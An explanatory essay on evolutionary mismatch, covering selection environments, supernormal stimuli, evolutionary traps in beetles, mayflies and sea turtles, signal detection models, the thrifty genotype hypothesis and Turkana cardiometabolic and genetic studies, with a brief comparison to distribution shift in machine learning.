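# Evolutionary mismatch: when competence shaped by past conditions fails in new ones

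## What selection prepares an organism, firm or model for

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped under the conditions where it evolved does harm, or helps less, under present ones. The usual example is the human liking for sweet food. For most of human history, sweetness signalled ripe fruit and other rich sources of energy. Food was often scarce, so people who sought out sweet things ate better. Now that shops are full of cheap sugar, the same liking can lead people to eat too much of it. Biologists, physicians and psychologists use the concept to explain why animals and people with well-adapted bodies and instincts can do badly when their surroundings change. The same reasoning applies to other products of selection, including firms and AI models.

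### Why selection responds only to the past

Selection is any process that keeps or copies some variants more than others according to their results. The variants have to differ in ways that affect how well they do, and later variants have to resemble the successful ones, through inheritance or another kind of copying. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides treat this as the logical core of Darwinism in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). A design that reproduces faster than its rivals becomes more common, usually until the whole population has it.

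Suppose some members of an ancestral population liked sweetness slightly more than others, partly for genetic reasons. They ate more ripe fruit, survived lean seasons more often and left more children, who inherited the preference. It could spread without anyone knowing about calories. A review of the field, *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describes the result as an if–then rule: if there is sweet food, eat it immediately. In that rule, sweetness is a cue, a perceptible sign that used to indicate something important.

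Selection also acts on firms, though more loosely. Firms differ in their routines for pricing, hiring and investing. Profitable firms grow, unprofitable ones close, and competitors imitate the survivors, though they may copy the wrong routines. When an AI model is trained, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the measured error. Each step replaces one version of the model with a slightly different one that tends to score better, so training fits the definition of selection even without a breeding population.

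The selection environment of a trait, routine or model is the set of past conditions under which selection produced it. For a biological trait, Tooby and Cosmides describe this environment as a "statistical composite" of the conditions that ancestors met, weighted by how often each occurred and how much it mattered for reproduction. They stress that it is not a single habitat or period. It also differs from trait to trait, so the human eye and the human capacity for language have different selection environments.

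A little notation shows what follows. Let *p(e)* be the share of past occasions on which condition *e* occurred, and *b(e)* the benefit of the trait in that condition, negative if the trait does harm. To a first approximation, selection makes the trait more common when

Σ *p(e)* × *b(e)* > 0,

where the sum runs over all conditions. (When conditions vary from one generation to the next, gains and losses compound, and a geometric average that gives more weight to rare disasters is the better measure.) A condition that has never occurred has *p(e)* = 0. Its term drops out of the sum whatever the value of *b(e)*, so selection proceeds in exactly the same way whether the trait would be harmless there or fatal. A trait can pass every test its lineage has ever met and still be ruinous in the next one.

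A trait therefore performs well today because past selection built it and because the present happens to resemble the past in the respects the trait depends on. The resemblance need not be general. Eyesight that evolved in foragers works well in an office because light behaves the same way there. Tooby and Cosmides draw the strong conclusion that present selection pressures have no role in explaining present design, since current selection can shape only later generations.

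Some intelligence researchers object that general intelligence evolved precisely to deal with novelty. Their critics reply that this is a contradiction, because only recurring conditions can select for anything. The philosopher Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defends the idea as coherent because novelty can itself recur. A lineage whose surroundings keep changing in ways that disrupt its existing traits is under steady pressure to become flexible. This seems logically right, but the lineage still depends indirectly on its past, because it acquires the kinds of flexibility that earlier changes required. Tooby and Cosmides make a similar point about conscious planning, which in their account still sorts new situations into categories inherited from old ones.

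### What counts as a mismatch

A mismatch involves a past environment, a present environment and a trait whose effect differs between them. The philosophers Griffiths and Bourrat (2023) generalize this in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*. In their schema, an organism is mismatched when its observable traits *P* do worse, by some measure of success *f*, in its actual environment *E*ₘ than they would in a reference environment *E*ᵣ, that is, when *f(P, E*ₘ*)* < *f(P, E*ᵣ*)*. For evolutionary mismatch, the reference environment is the one in which selection shaped the traits, and the measure of success is expected reproduction.

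The choice of measure matters in practice because a person who develops diabetes at sixty, after raising a family, has lost much health but perhaps very little reproductive success. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, defines mismatch more narrowly, in genetic terms, as a case where previously adaptive alleles (variants of a gene) are no longer favored in a new environment. This definition is convenient for medicine but does not apply to a firm's routines or a model's weights, whereas Griffiths and Bourrat's schema extends easily to both.

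Philosophers also disagree about whether a mismatch has to be bad. Lloyd, Wilson and Sober, whose definition Cofnas quotes, use the term only when the consequences are harmful. Cofnas uses it whenever the environment stops a trait from producing the effect that selection kept it for, and points out that this can be good for the organism. Mice may have mechanisms for escaping from cats. Where there are no cats, these mechanisms do nothing, but the mice are better off.

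Distinguishing a trait's contribution from its owner's overall welfare resolves much of this disagreement. Abundant food is good for people because far fewer of them starve. But a strong liking for sweetness helps them less when food is abundant than it did when food was scarce, and may do net harm. In a famine, everyone does worse, but the liking is more useful. In the notation above, mismatch means that *b* was positive in the selection environment and is lower now. By this definition, a mouse's tendency to flee cats is mismatched in a house without cats, even though the mouse is better off there.

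The sweetness example also shows that a rule can fail in two ways. Sugar in a soft drink still delivers energy, so sweetness remains an accurate cue, but extra energy no longer improves most people's chances of survival. With a calorie-free sweetener, the cue itself is false. Biologists use the term "evolutionary trap" for cases where a once reliable cue leads an organism to choose something that harms it. The example is simplified, since overeating may owe as much to the mechanisms that regulate appetite as to a preference for sweet things.

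Harm from a trait that was never useful can look like evolutionary mismatch. Tooby and Cosmides sort the products of evolution into adaptations, by-products of adaptations and random effects. The whiteness of bones is a by-product of their minerals and did not help our ancestors. If some modern circumstance made white bones a handicap, the trait would do worse now than in the past, but no past usefulness would have been lost. A claim of evolutionary mismatch therefore needs evidence that the trait once helped, as well as evidence that it now does harm. Tooby and Cosmides look for signs of design, such as economy, precision and reliability, that make it unlikely that a trait fits an ancestral problem by chance. Griffiths and Bourrat add that uncertainty about ancestral conditions limits how rigorous mismatch explanations can be. They consider these explanations strongest when a condition stayed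 roughly constant through human evolution and then changed in a documented way, as with the near disappearance of intestinal worms in rich countries. The arrival of cheap refined sugar comes close to meeting that standard.

Selection on the wrong measure can also look like mismatch. A fruit grower who wants nourishing apples but keeps seed only from the sweetest may end up with sweet apples that are poor food. The orchard hasn't changed; the grower selected for the wrong trait, and testing the first harvest for nourishment would reveal the problem. Natural selection creates a similar problem for people because it favors reproduction, while people care about other things. *The Evolutionary Misfit*, a review of chronic disease, describes bodies that are good enough for reproduction but less than ideal for long-term health. An ancestral forager whose teeth rotted in old age from eating honey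 had this problem rather than mismatch, because the liking for honey evolved in that same environment.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better measure would help the fruit grower, but it would not help when selection correctly fitted a trait to conditions that have since disappeared. The two problems often occur together, because a proxy can track the real goal well under old conditions and badly under new ones.

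### Where the idea came from

The founders of the modern synthesis, the mid-twentieth-century union of Darwin's theory with genetics, already knew that an environment can change faster than natural selection can adapt organisms to it. Griffiths and Bourrat trace the medical use of this idea, under the name "adaptive lag," to the geneticist James Neel, who argued in the 1950s that diets high in fat and salt placed new demands on human metabolism. The alternative term "mismatch" was introduced only in 1988. By then, researchers who studied behavior had developed their own version of the idea.

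In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, a review of work on animal signals, the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen (1948) argued that innate behavior responds to a few "sign stimuli" and ignores the rest of the situation. Male sticklebacks, small fish that turn red underneath in the breeding season, defend territories against other males. When experimenters put models into more than 20 occupied territories, the owners attacked crude models with red undersides much more intensely than lifelike models without the red. A male reared alone, which had never seen another stickleback, responded to the same signs.

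An artificial object can exaggerate a sign that an animal responds to beyond anything found in nature. Tinbergen called such objects supernormal stimuli. A biology textbook from Macmillan describes a goose that tries to retrieve a soccer ball more vigorously than a normal egg. The ball is larger than any egg a goose would naturally encounter, so ancestral geese that preferred bigger eggs were not disadvantaged by having no upper limit on that preference.

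*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of cichlid fish that shelter in empty snail shells, offers some support for that explanation. The researchers printed replica shells with features up to three standard deviations above the natural average. The most common pattern was an open-ended preference, in which the fish favored the most exaggerated shells. The researchers suggest that such preferences can evolve when the benefit of favoring slight exaggeration outweighs the harm of choosing something too extreme. Even the largest shells were plausible in nature, so the experiment found no upper limit within that range but did not test what the fish would prefer beyond it. Concentrated sugar is a fair human analogue, and in The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli*, Deirdre Barrett extends Tinbergen's idea to human instincts for food, sex and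 territory.

Griffiths and Bourrat recount that John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist known for work on the bond between infants and their mothers, introduced the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" in the 1960s. He used it for the environment in which human instinctive behavior evolved, and argued that no civilized setting matches it because human life had changed so quickly. Humans had lived by foraging for about two million years, while agriculture was some ten thousand years old, or half a percent of that time. Bowlby cautioned that the older environment was not necessarily better or happier, and that whether a given instinct still worked in a city was a matter for research.

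Tooby and Cosmides turned this into a general doctrine, against considerable opposition. Many behavioral biologists explained what animals and people do by its current effect on reproduction. Austin Hughes, whom they quote, considered appeals to past advantages methodologically weak, and Paul Turke objected that the past cannot be observed. Tooby and Cosmides replied to Turke that present bodies and minds are a record of past selection.

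Tooby and Cosmides illustrated the disagreement with Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up together in small groups and, as adults, reportedly showed little sexual interest in one another. On the view they opposed, a researcher would look for some reproductive advantage in this avoidance. They attributed it instead to a mechanism that dampens attraction between people who spend early childhood together, who under ancestral conditions were mostly siblings. In the kibbutzim, the same mechanism acted on unrelated children. This explanation does not depend on whether the avoidance is now advantageous.

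In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the best-known statement of the position, Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" as opposed to "fitness-maximizers." The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives a test of the difference. If taste maximized fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. An essay at Read the Sequences adds that hunter-gatherers had nothing like chocolate, so selection could not have adapted human taste to it.

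### The same problem in machine learning

Evolutionary mismatch has a counterpart in machine learning called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. The arithmetic is close to that of natural selection. Training lowers the model's average error, Σ *p(x)* × *error(x)*, where *p(x)* is the share of training examples of type *x*. A type absent from the training data has no weight in this sum, so the model's behavior on it is a by-product of training on other types.

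A model trained to estimate the energy in food from its taste, using data on fruit, honey and vegetables, would learn to associate sweetness with high energy. It would then greatly overestimate the energy in a diet drink. Testing it on fruit and honey held back from training would not reveal this error. High scores on data from the same source directly show only that the model has learned its selection environment.

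The comparison between evolution and model training is limited because developers choose training data, whereas nobody chose ancestral conditions. Developers who foresee diet drinks can include them in the training set, give extra weight to rare cases, or simulate events that have never happened. But they can include only what they think of, and they may not know the right answer for a truly unprecedented situation.

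Mismatch becomes a serious question about AI when decisions are long-range. A decision whose results take decades to appear gives the decision-maker little feedback and usually no second attempt. Population-level selection may still provide some feedback, as whole agents, firms or models with poor long-range judgment fail and others survive or spread in their place. But that selection covers only conditions that have already occurred. Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could create conditions that no firm has survived and no training set contains. It is uncertain whether competence selected by past markets or by training would hold in those conditions.

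## Animal behavior triggered by misleading cues

Animals often have to choose before they can know the result. A bird choosing a wood in spring can't count the insects that will be there when its chicks hatch, so it may judge by how fresh and green the leaves are. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, point out that such cues are usually at least one step removed from the reason selection favored the choice.

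Animals evolve to respond to cues that accompany a benefit. An evolutionary trap forms when a cue no longer accompanies the benefit, usually because people have changed the surroundings, but the animals keep responding as before. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) coined the term in *Ecological and evolutionary traps* for any decision that goes wrong in this way, and kept the older term "ecological trap" for bad choices of habitat.

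### Beetles, mayflies and turtles

In the best-known case, male Australian jewel beetles tried to mate with discarded "stubbies," short brown beer bottles with small bumps around the base. The biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described the behavior in 1983. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts how they placed four stubbies on open ground where passing males could see them. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted bottles in all, and each stayed until the researchers removed it from the bottle. One stayed on while ants bit its genitals. WGBH's edition of the same article adds that the bottles had long been dry, so beer was not the attraction.

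Males of this beetle species recognize females by their size, red-brown color and bumpy texture. A stubby beer bottle has all of these features and is far larger than any female, which makes it a supernormal stimulus, like the soccer ball that a goose tries to retrieve. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) reports that males mobbed the bottles and ignored fertile females nearby. However, the trial's sample was only six beetles, and it did not show how much the mistake harmed the population.

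Over a decade, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics saw mayflies swarm, mate and lay eggs on roads beside the streams they came from (*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, 1998). A female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and eggs laid on asphalt die. Many of these roads were dry, which counts against entomologists' earlier idea that wet roads attracted mayflies by shining like water. Their other explanation, that roads served as landmarks for the swarms, doesn't account for the egg-laying, because mayflies don't normally lay eggs on landmarks.

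The researchers suspected that the mayflies were responding to polarized light. Light reflected from water vibrates mostly in the horizontal plane, and many water insects find water by detecting this. The researchers laid sheets of different materials on a road beside a mountain creek near Budapest, shuffled their positions, and counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimeter square of each sheet in 30 seconds. In fourteen counts on one evening in May 1996, they recorded 530 landings on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminum foil. In later tests, matt black cloth attracted almost no mayflies, although it was about as dark as the black plastic. The sheets did not differ in temperature.

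Polarization did match the mayflies' choices. The black plastic polarized 55% of the light it reflected and dry asphalt 31%, against 9% for the matt black cloth and 3% for the foil. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that the reflected light was no longer horizontally polarized, the mayflies stopped swarming over it. Ripples and shade made the creek's polarization patchy, while the asphalt's was more uniform, so a road can provide a more consistent cue for water than a creek does. The experiment identified the cue convincingly, but it compared only artificial surfaces and never offered the mayflies a choice between road and creek.

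Newly hatched sea turtles emerge at night and crawl toward the broadest, brightest part of the low horizon, which on a natural beach lies over the sea. Witherington explains in *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?* that this cue works even when a full moon is over the land, because moonlight spreads through the air and brightens every direction. This contradicts a popular account that hatchlings follow the moon. A lamp can mislead them because it looks bright from close by and leaves the other directions dark.

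McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, measured how often hatchlings stray from the path to the sea on a built-up stretch of the Florida coast. Survey teams read the tracks in the sand each morning from April to October. Between 2018 and 2023, hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests, and at 377 of them (36%) at least five hatchlings had strayed. At those nests, an average of 54% of the hatchlings went astray. About 39% of the strays eventually reached the water, while 6% reached roads and parking lots. The survey had no dark beach for comparison, so it can't show how many would have strayed without artificial light. But hatchlings strayed more often on nights with less moonlight, when lamps stand out more, which fits the explanation that artificial light misleads them.

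### When responding pays

These animals are not behaving foolishly by the standards of their past. Suppose a male beetle meets an object that triggers its mating response. Let *p* be the chance that the object is a real mate, *B* the benefit if it is, and *C* the cost if it is not. Responding pays when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

In an invented example, a male gains 10 units by responding to a real mate and loses 1 by responding to anything else. In the selection environment, 95% of the objects that trigger the response are real mates, so the average gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45. The response is beneficial on average as long as real mates make up more than 1/11, or about 9%, of those objects. On a roadside where bottles outnumber females by nineteen to one, the share is 5% and the male loses 0.45 on average.

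These averages may also explain why selection had not made the males more discerning. In the old environment, a male that never made a mistake would have averaged 9.5, compared with 9.45 for a male that mounted everything with the right look. Even a slight loss from inspecting more closely would have cancelled the advantage. On the littered roadside, the male that never makes a mistake gains 0.5 while the ordinary male loses 0.45, but by then the population consists of ordinary males. A loss of 1 per mistake is also a low estimate for a beetle that won't leave the bottle. If a mistake loses as much as a mating gains, mounting everything with the right look produces a net loss once real mates make up less than half of the objects that trigger it.

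Real cues vary in strength, and signal detection theory extends the rule to cover this. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, use it for prey that must decide whether a sound or shape means a predator. Applied to the beetle, with *p* now the share of real mates among all the objects it meets, the theory says to respond to a signal *x* when

P(*x* | mate) / P(*x* | not a mate) > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*C* / *B*].

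With the invented numbers for the old environment, the right-hand side is about 0.005. The male should respond even when a wrong object is well over a hundred times more likely than a real mate to give the signal, because real mates are so common and mistakes do so little harm. On the roadside the figure rises to 1.9, and a well-adapted male would be much choosier. But demanding a stronger signal would not stop it from responding to the bottles, because a supernormal object gives a stronger signal than a real female.

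Trimmer and colleagues were mainly interested in the opposite mistake, when animals flee from something harmless. They simulated prey that kept their old threshold for alarm after harmless newcomers, such as ecotourists, arrived. Fleeing from tourists used up the prey's energy reserves, so they had to feed even when predators might be near. More prey died as a result, although none starved.

Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues use models in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* to show that more predators can make prey less responsive to an ambiguous cue. The simple rule implies the opposite because it treats gains and losses as fixed, but the value of surviving now depends partly on how dangerous the future will be.

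### Equal-preference and severe traps

In an equal-preference trap, animals choose a bad option as readily as a good one, while in a severe trap they prefer the bad option. Robertson and Hutto illustrate the difference with a bird that chooses its habitat by how green the vegetation is. If foresters spray part of a forest with insecticide, the sprayed part looks the same but holds less food, and the birds settle in both parts equally. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the sprayed part looks better and draws birds out of good habitat. A severe trap therefore tends to do more damage to a population. People can also create a severe trap without lowering habitat quality, by adding an exaggerated cue to a place that was always poor.

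This sets a demanding standard of proof. Researchers have to show that animals prefer the suspected trap, or at least don't avoid it, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well than those choosing an available alternative. Finding many animals in a bad place doesn't show that they prefer it, because stronger rivals may have driven them there. Schlaepfer and colleagues had defined traps broadly enough to include food, mates and the timing of breeding, and *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) applied the same tests across that wider range. By these tests, the beetles were in a severe trap if males did pass over real females for bottles. Mayfly eggs laid on asphalt all die, but it remains unclear whether females prefer the road to the creek.

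In 2006 Robertson and Hutto found only a few solid examples of ecological traps in the literature. By 2019 Robertson and Blumstein counted 100 species in well-documented traps of all kinds, from 43 of the 594 papers they examined. About half of these species were threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of birds and 20% of mammals. Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that biologists may study rare animals more closely, so the difference does not establish that traps endanger species.

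Effects on whole populations are harder to document than mistakes by individuals. The review *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* notes that turtles' slow growth makes long-term harm difficult to measure. Still, Robertson and Blumstein report that an ecological trap wiped out a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly. The models in Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson's *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) suggest that extinction is more likely when people degrade habitat that animals already use than when they add a new trap beside it.

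### Which species make the mistake

The most obvious predictor of whether an inherited response will work against a new predator is how closely that predator resembles familiar ones. Australian bush rats defend themselves more strongly against unfamiliar predators that are closely related to familiar ones, so they respond correctly without any learning. An evolutionary history of varied dangers often helps too. Animals from islands without predators tend to ignore signs of danger because those signs never mattered to their ancestors.

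*Prey Responses to Exotic Predators* (Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih, 2019) presents a model in which prey that evolved where safe and dangerous situations were easy to tell apart can be more vulnerable to new predators. Trimmer and colleagues found a similar pattern for false alarms, with harmless newcomers doing the most damage where the old cues had cleanly separated safety from danger. When a cue is very reliable, selection for a second check is weak. If these models are right, good past performance can be a sign of vulnerability. The models don't support a simple ranking, though, since under some conditions a history of abundant predators makes prey do worse.

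The responses available to an animal also matter. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (Pollack, Munson and colleagues, 2022) extends signal detection theory to animals that can approach, avoid or ignore something new. Its framework separates moderate traps from severe ones, and also covers animals that fail to use a beneficial new resource. Field biologists can test the framework's predictions, but that doesn't show the predictions are accurate.

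### How some animals escape

Almost all animals can learn, but Greggor and colleagues (2019) argue in their review, *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, that animals often fail to correct these mistakes. To learn, an animal has to survive its mistake, perceive the result and connect it with the cue. It gets no second attempt if the choice is fatal or comes only once in a lifetime. A frog that lays eggs in a pond and leaves will never find out that the pond dried up. Primates, by contrast, have learned to disable hunters' snares.

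Learning can also reinforce harmful behavior. Gannets can learn to follow fishing boats because the waste is an easy meal, even though it is unsuitable for their chicks. One parasitic wasp lays its eggs in those of an exotic stink bug, where its young can't develop. Bertoldi, Rondoni and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Learning can be detrimental for a parasitic wasp* that experience with this host can make the problem worse.

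Evolution can correct a misguided response more slowly than learning does, but it doesn't require any individual to understand what went wrong. Spindle ermine moths fly to lamps at night, which exposes them to predators and keeps them from mating. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert collected caterpillars from five brightly lit urban populations and six dark rural ones, raised them under the same conditions, and released the adults in a large cage with a light trap at the far end. The urban moths had a 30% weaker tendency to fly to the light. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, later measured 680 of the same specimens and found that the urban moths had slightly smaller wings. Moths with smaller wings were less likely to reach the light, and this pattern was stronger in females.

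This is good but not conclusive evidence of rapid evolution. The caterpillars had spent their first days in the wild, so early experience or effects passed on by their mothers could explain part of the difference. The change may also have a drawback, since moths that fly less may have more trouble moving between scattered patches of habitat.

Other populations don't change even under deliberate selection. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) selected spider mites for their choice of host plant for ten generations. At the end, the mites still preferred cucumber to tomato, even though the preference had become harmful by then. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population can fall below the size it needs to survive before it has adapted.

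People can sometimes fix the problem by changing the cue. Robertson and Blumstein report that after the manufacturer of the stubbies removed the bumps, males went back to mating with females. Solar panels attract water insects for the same reason asphalt does, and a grid of white lines on the panels prevents this. Turtles have been harder to help. In the Florida survey, hatchlings strayed at 5 of the 23 nests with light barriers and at 372 of the 1,025 without them, which suggests that barriers help, but very few nests had them. Even amber lamps sold as turtle-friendly can lead hatchlings astray.

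## Modern diets, modern dangers and human biology

Biologists can raise city moths and country moths under the same conditions and compare them. They can't do this with people, so claims about human mismatch usually rest on comparisons between groups that differ in many ways at once. That makes it hard to show both that selection once favored a trait and that the trait's effects are now worse.

Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set out three criteria for attributing a disease to evolutionary mismatch. The disease should be more common or more severe in the new environment, a specific difference between the old and new environments should account for it, and the biological mechanism should be known. At the genetic level, the mechanism would be a variant that spread through selection and improves health under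 the old conditions but damages it under the new ones.

An invented example shows why this is hard to establish. Suppose a disease affects 4% of herders who carry a certain genetic variant and 6% of those who don't. In the city, it affects 20% of carriers and 12% of non-carriers. The variant used to lower the risk by 2 percentage points and now raises it by 8, so it is mismatched. If the city figures were instead 14% and 16%, the disease would still be more common in both groups than among herders, but the variant would still lower the risk by 2 points. To distinguish these two cases, researchers have to compare carriers with non-carriers in both places and look for what geneticists call a gene-by-environment interaction. If everybody carries the variant, they can't make this comparison, even though the variant may be doing harm.

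Lea and colleagues know of only a handful of clear cases. Some variants of the gene *APOL1*, common in African populations, protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. In the United States, where people don't catch sleeping sickness, the same variants raise African Americans' risk of kidney disease. The variants may well have harmed kidneys in Africa too, but this would still be a mismatch because the benefit has gone.

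### The thrifty genotype

In 1962 the geneticist James Neel tried to explain why diabetes, a harmful disease that runs in families, was so common in industrial countries. He proposed that famines had been frequent enough in the human past to favor a "thrifty" genotype. He thought people who had it produced more insulin and stored more fat when food was plentiful, which made them more likely to survive the next shortage. Once food was always plentiful, they kept storing fat and became ill. *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses* (Brassington, Arner and colleagues, 2024) traces what became of the idea.

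The premise about famine has not held up well. According to Brassington and colleagues, cross-cultural data do not show that hunter-gatherers were especially prone to famine. They move, switch foods and share food. Sharing especially weakens selection by famine, because selection depends on some people doing better than others, and a group that pools its food tends to go hungry together. Farmers who depended on a single harvest may have faced stronger selection by famine. Saad and Santos (2024), in *The Microbiota and Evolution of Obesity*, add that infections and diarrhea cause many famine deaths, so a strong immune system might have saved more people than stored fat.

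Science News' *Ancient famine-fighting genes can't explain obesity* reports a different objection from the biologist John Speakman. If genes for obesity helped people survive, most people should have inherited them, yet 60 to 70 percent of Americans were not obese. This is a strong argument against a single gene with a large effect, which is roughly what Neel had in mind. It is weaker against hundreds of variants with small effects, since selection changes the frequency of each one slowly. But Speakman also calculated that 32 variants linked to body mass would help someone close to starvation only very slightly.

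Wang and Speakman then looked for traces of past selection at 115 variants linked to obesity and found very little support for the thrifty genotype. Nine variants showed signs of selection, so Saad and Santos slightly overstate the result when they describe the search as finding no evidence of it. But in five of the nine, selection had favored the version that keeps people lean, and about six of 115 variants would pass Wang and Speakman's threshold by chance if each were tested once.

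Speakman's own explanation is that the genes are "drifty." Early humans who grew too heavy were easy prey, so selection kept body weight down. After people acquired fire and weapons, this pressure eased, and variants that promote fatness spread by chance. If so, the tendency to obesity was never useful, and losing it would not have harmed our ancestors. The tendency would then be more like the whiteness of bones, which Tooby and Cosmides describe, than like a mismatch. Brassington and colleagues consider the drifty account poorly tested so far.

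Some genetic evidence supports Neel's idea. Many Samoans carry a variant of the gene *CREBRF* that shows signs of past selection. In laboratory cells, it reduces energy use and increases fat storage, and carriers are 1.3 times as likely to be obese. This is close to what Neel predicted, but carriers are also less likely to have type 2 diabetes, the disease his hypothesis was meant to explain. A review, *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective*, presents a region of chromosome 2 as the first proof of a thrifty gene. But that region also contains the gene that lets adults digest milk, so selection for milk drinking could have left the same traces.

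Searches across many variants have produced mixed results as well. One found that variants linked to coronary artery disease had been under selection more often than chance would predict, while another found no such pattern among 30 variants linked to diabetes and obesity. Thrift may also be a trait of the whole species. Humans have brains that use a lot of energy, long lives and more body fat than other primates, and Brassington and colleagues suggest that all of us may be vulnerable when food is abundant. This may be the most plausible version of Neel's hypothesis, but it is the hardest to test genetically, because there may be no people without the trait to use for comparison.

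### Herders who moved to the city

The Turkana of northwest Kenya offer an unusually good comparison because people with much the same ancestry live in very different ways. They are traditionally nomadic herders who live largely on milk, meat and blood from their animals, but in recent decades some have given up herding or moved to cities. For *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health*, Lea, Martins and colleagues (2020) interviewed and examined 1,226 adults at 44 locations. They compared herders, people in the same remote region who no longer herded, and people in urban areas of central Kenya.

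None of the herders was obese, and 6.4% had high blood pressure. The researchers measured ten markers of health, including blood sugar, cholesterol and waist size, and calculated the share of each person's results that fell beyond clinical cutoffs for disease. The table shows the average share for each group, with two measures of how its way of life had changed. Each range spans the averages for men and women.

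| Group | Results beyond clinical cutoffs | People who often use sugar | People per 5 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herders | 4.0% | 3–4% | 14–21 |
| Rural, not herding | 6.8% | 38–47% | 32–46 |
| Urban | 13.4% | 95% | 173–193 |

The two rural groups did not differ detectably on the ten separate markers. Urban people did worse than both on most of them, with a body mass index (weight relative to height) 8 to 10% higher. Lea and colleagues conclude that a modest change in lifestyle does little harm and that health deteriorates only after some threshold. This seems right if lifestyle is measured by sugar use, since the rural people who had stopped herding were almost halfway to the urban diet with little apparent harm. But in population density, they were barely closer to urban conditions than the herders were. Three groups are too few to locate a threshold or to identify which change in lifestyle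 pushes people past it.

Even the urban Turkana were far healthier than Americans, for whom 38.8% of results were beyond the cutoffs. That comparison can't separate the effects of genes and lifestyle, though, and blood pressure did not fit the pattern. Comparing Turkana with one another removes much of the genetic difference because they share ancestry, but people who choose to move to a city may differ from those who stay. *The effects of lifestyle change on indicators of cardiometabolic health*, a smaller survey of 225 herders from the neighboring Daasanach people, found a similar gradient, with higher blood pressure among those who lived closer to a market.

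The researchers also looked for what made city life unhealthy. Processed carbohydrates, cooking fat and the loss of milk and blood from the diet accounted for part of the difference in waist size and body mass. Broader measures, such as population density and type of job, accounted for more. These probably reflect things the survey did not measure, such as total calories, exercise and stress. *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health* draws a similar conclusion from two Indigenous groups undergoing rapid change.

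In the Turkana data, people born in densely populated places had worse health as adults wherever they later lived, and the effects of early and adult surroundings added up. This did not support one theory of mismatch within a lifetime, which holds that a child's body uses early conditions to predict adult ones. If that were so, people born in poor rural places should suffer most when they move to a city.

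The 2020 survey showed worse health in a new environment but contained no genetic evidence of past selection. Several of the same researchers looked for that evidence in Lea, Caldas and colleagues (2025), *Adaptations to water stress and pastoralism in the Turkana of northwest Kenya*. They sequenced 367 genomes, 308 from Turkana people and the rest from neighboring groups. Lack of water seemed a likely source of selection, since urine tests on 175 herders indicated that 89% were at least slightly dehydrated. The researchers used three statistical tests that detect different traces of selection, and found eight regions of DNA that ranked in the top 1% on all three.

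One of these regions lies near *STC1*, a gene active in the kidney that experiments have linked to water shortage. Mice that went without water for 24 hours had more of its protein in their kidneys, and human kidney cells made more *STC1* when exposed to antidiuretic hormone, which makes the kidneys retain water. The same region showed signs of selection in 95 Daasanach, who also herd animals in dry country. The researchers estimate that selection began within roughly the last 7,000 years, about when herding spread and East Africa became drier. They put the reproductive advantage at around 4% per generation, similar to estimates for the ability to digest milk as an adult, but warn that both estimates are uncertain.

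The link to the Turkana's own kidneys is weaker. The researchers could test six variants in 447 people. Two were associated with levels of urea, a waste product that kidneys remove, but both narrowly missed a 5% limit on the rate of false discoveries. The versions of the gene region common among the Turkana are also nearly universal outside Africa, including in places without deserts. Lea and colleagues suggest that these versions may have spread there by chance after a small group of people left Africa.

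Urea and creatinine, both markers of kidney function, differed between urban Turkana and rural herders in the sample of 447. In blood samples from 230 people, the activity of genes involved in inflammation and the response to heat also differed between the city and the countryside. Variants near genes whose activity differed tended to show more evidence of past selection. This suggests that genes shaped by life as herders may respond to life in the city.

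The Turkana study by Lea and colleagues does not establish a genetic mismatch. They did not identify the causal variant near *STC1* or show that the selected variant causes disease in cities. Differences in urea between desert and urban Turkana are also ambiguous, because the body makes urea from protein and urban Turkana eat much less meat. Establishing a mismatch would require comparing carriers with non-carriers in both settings and showing that the variant helps in the desert and harms in the city.

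### Food, exercise and obesity

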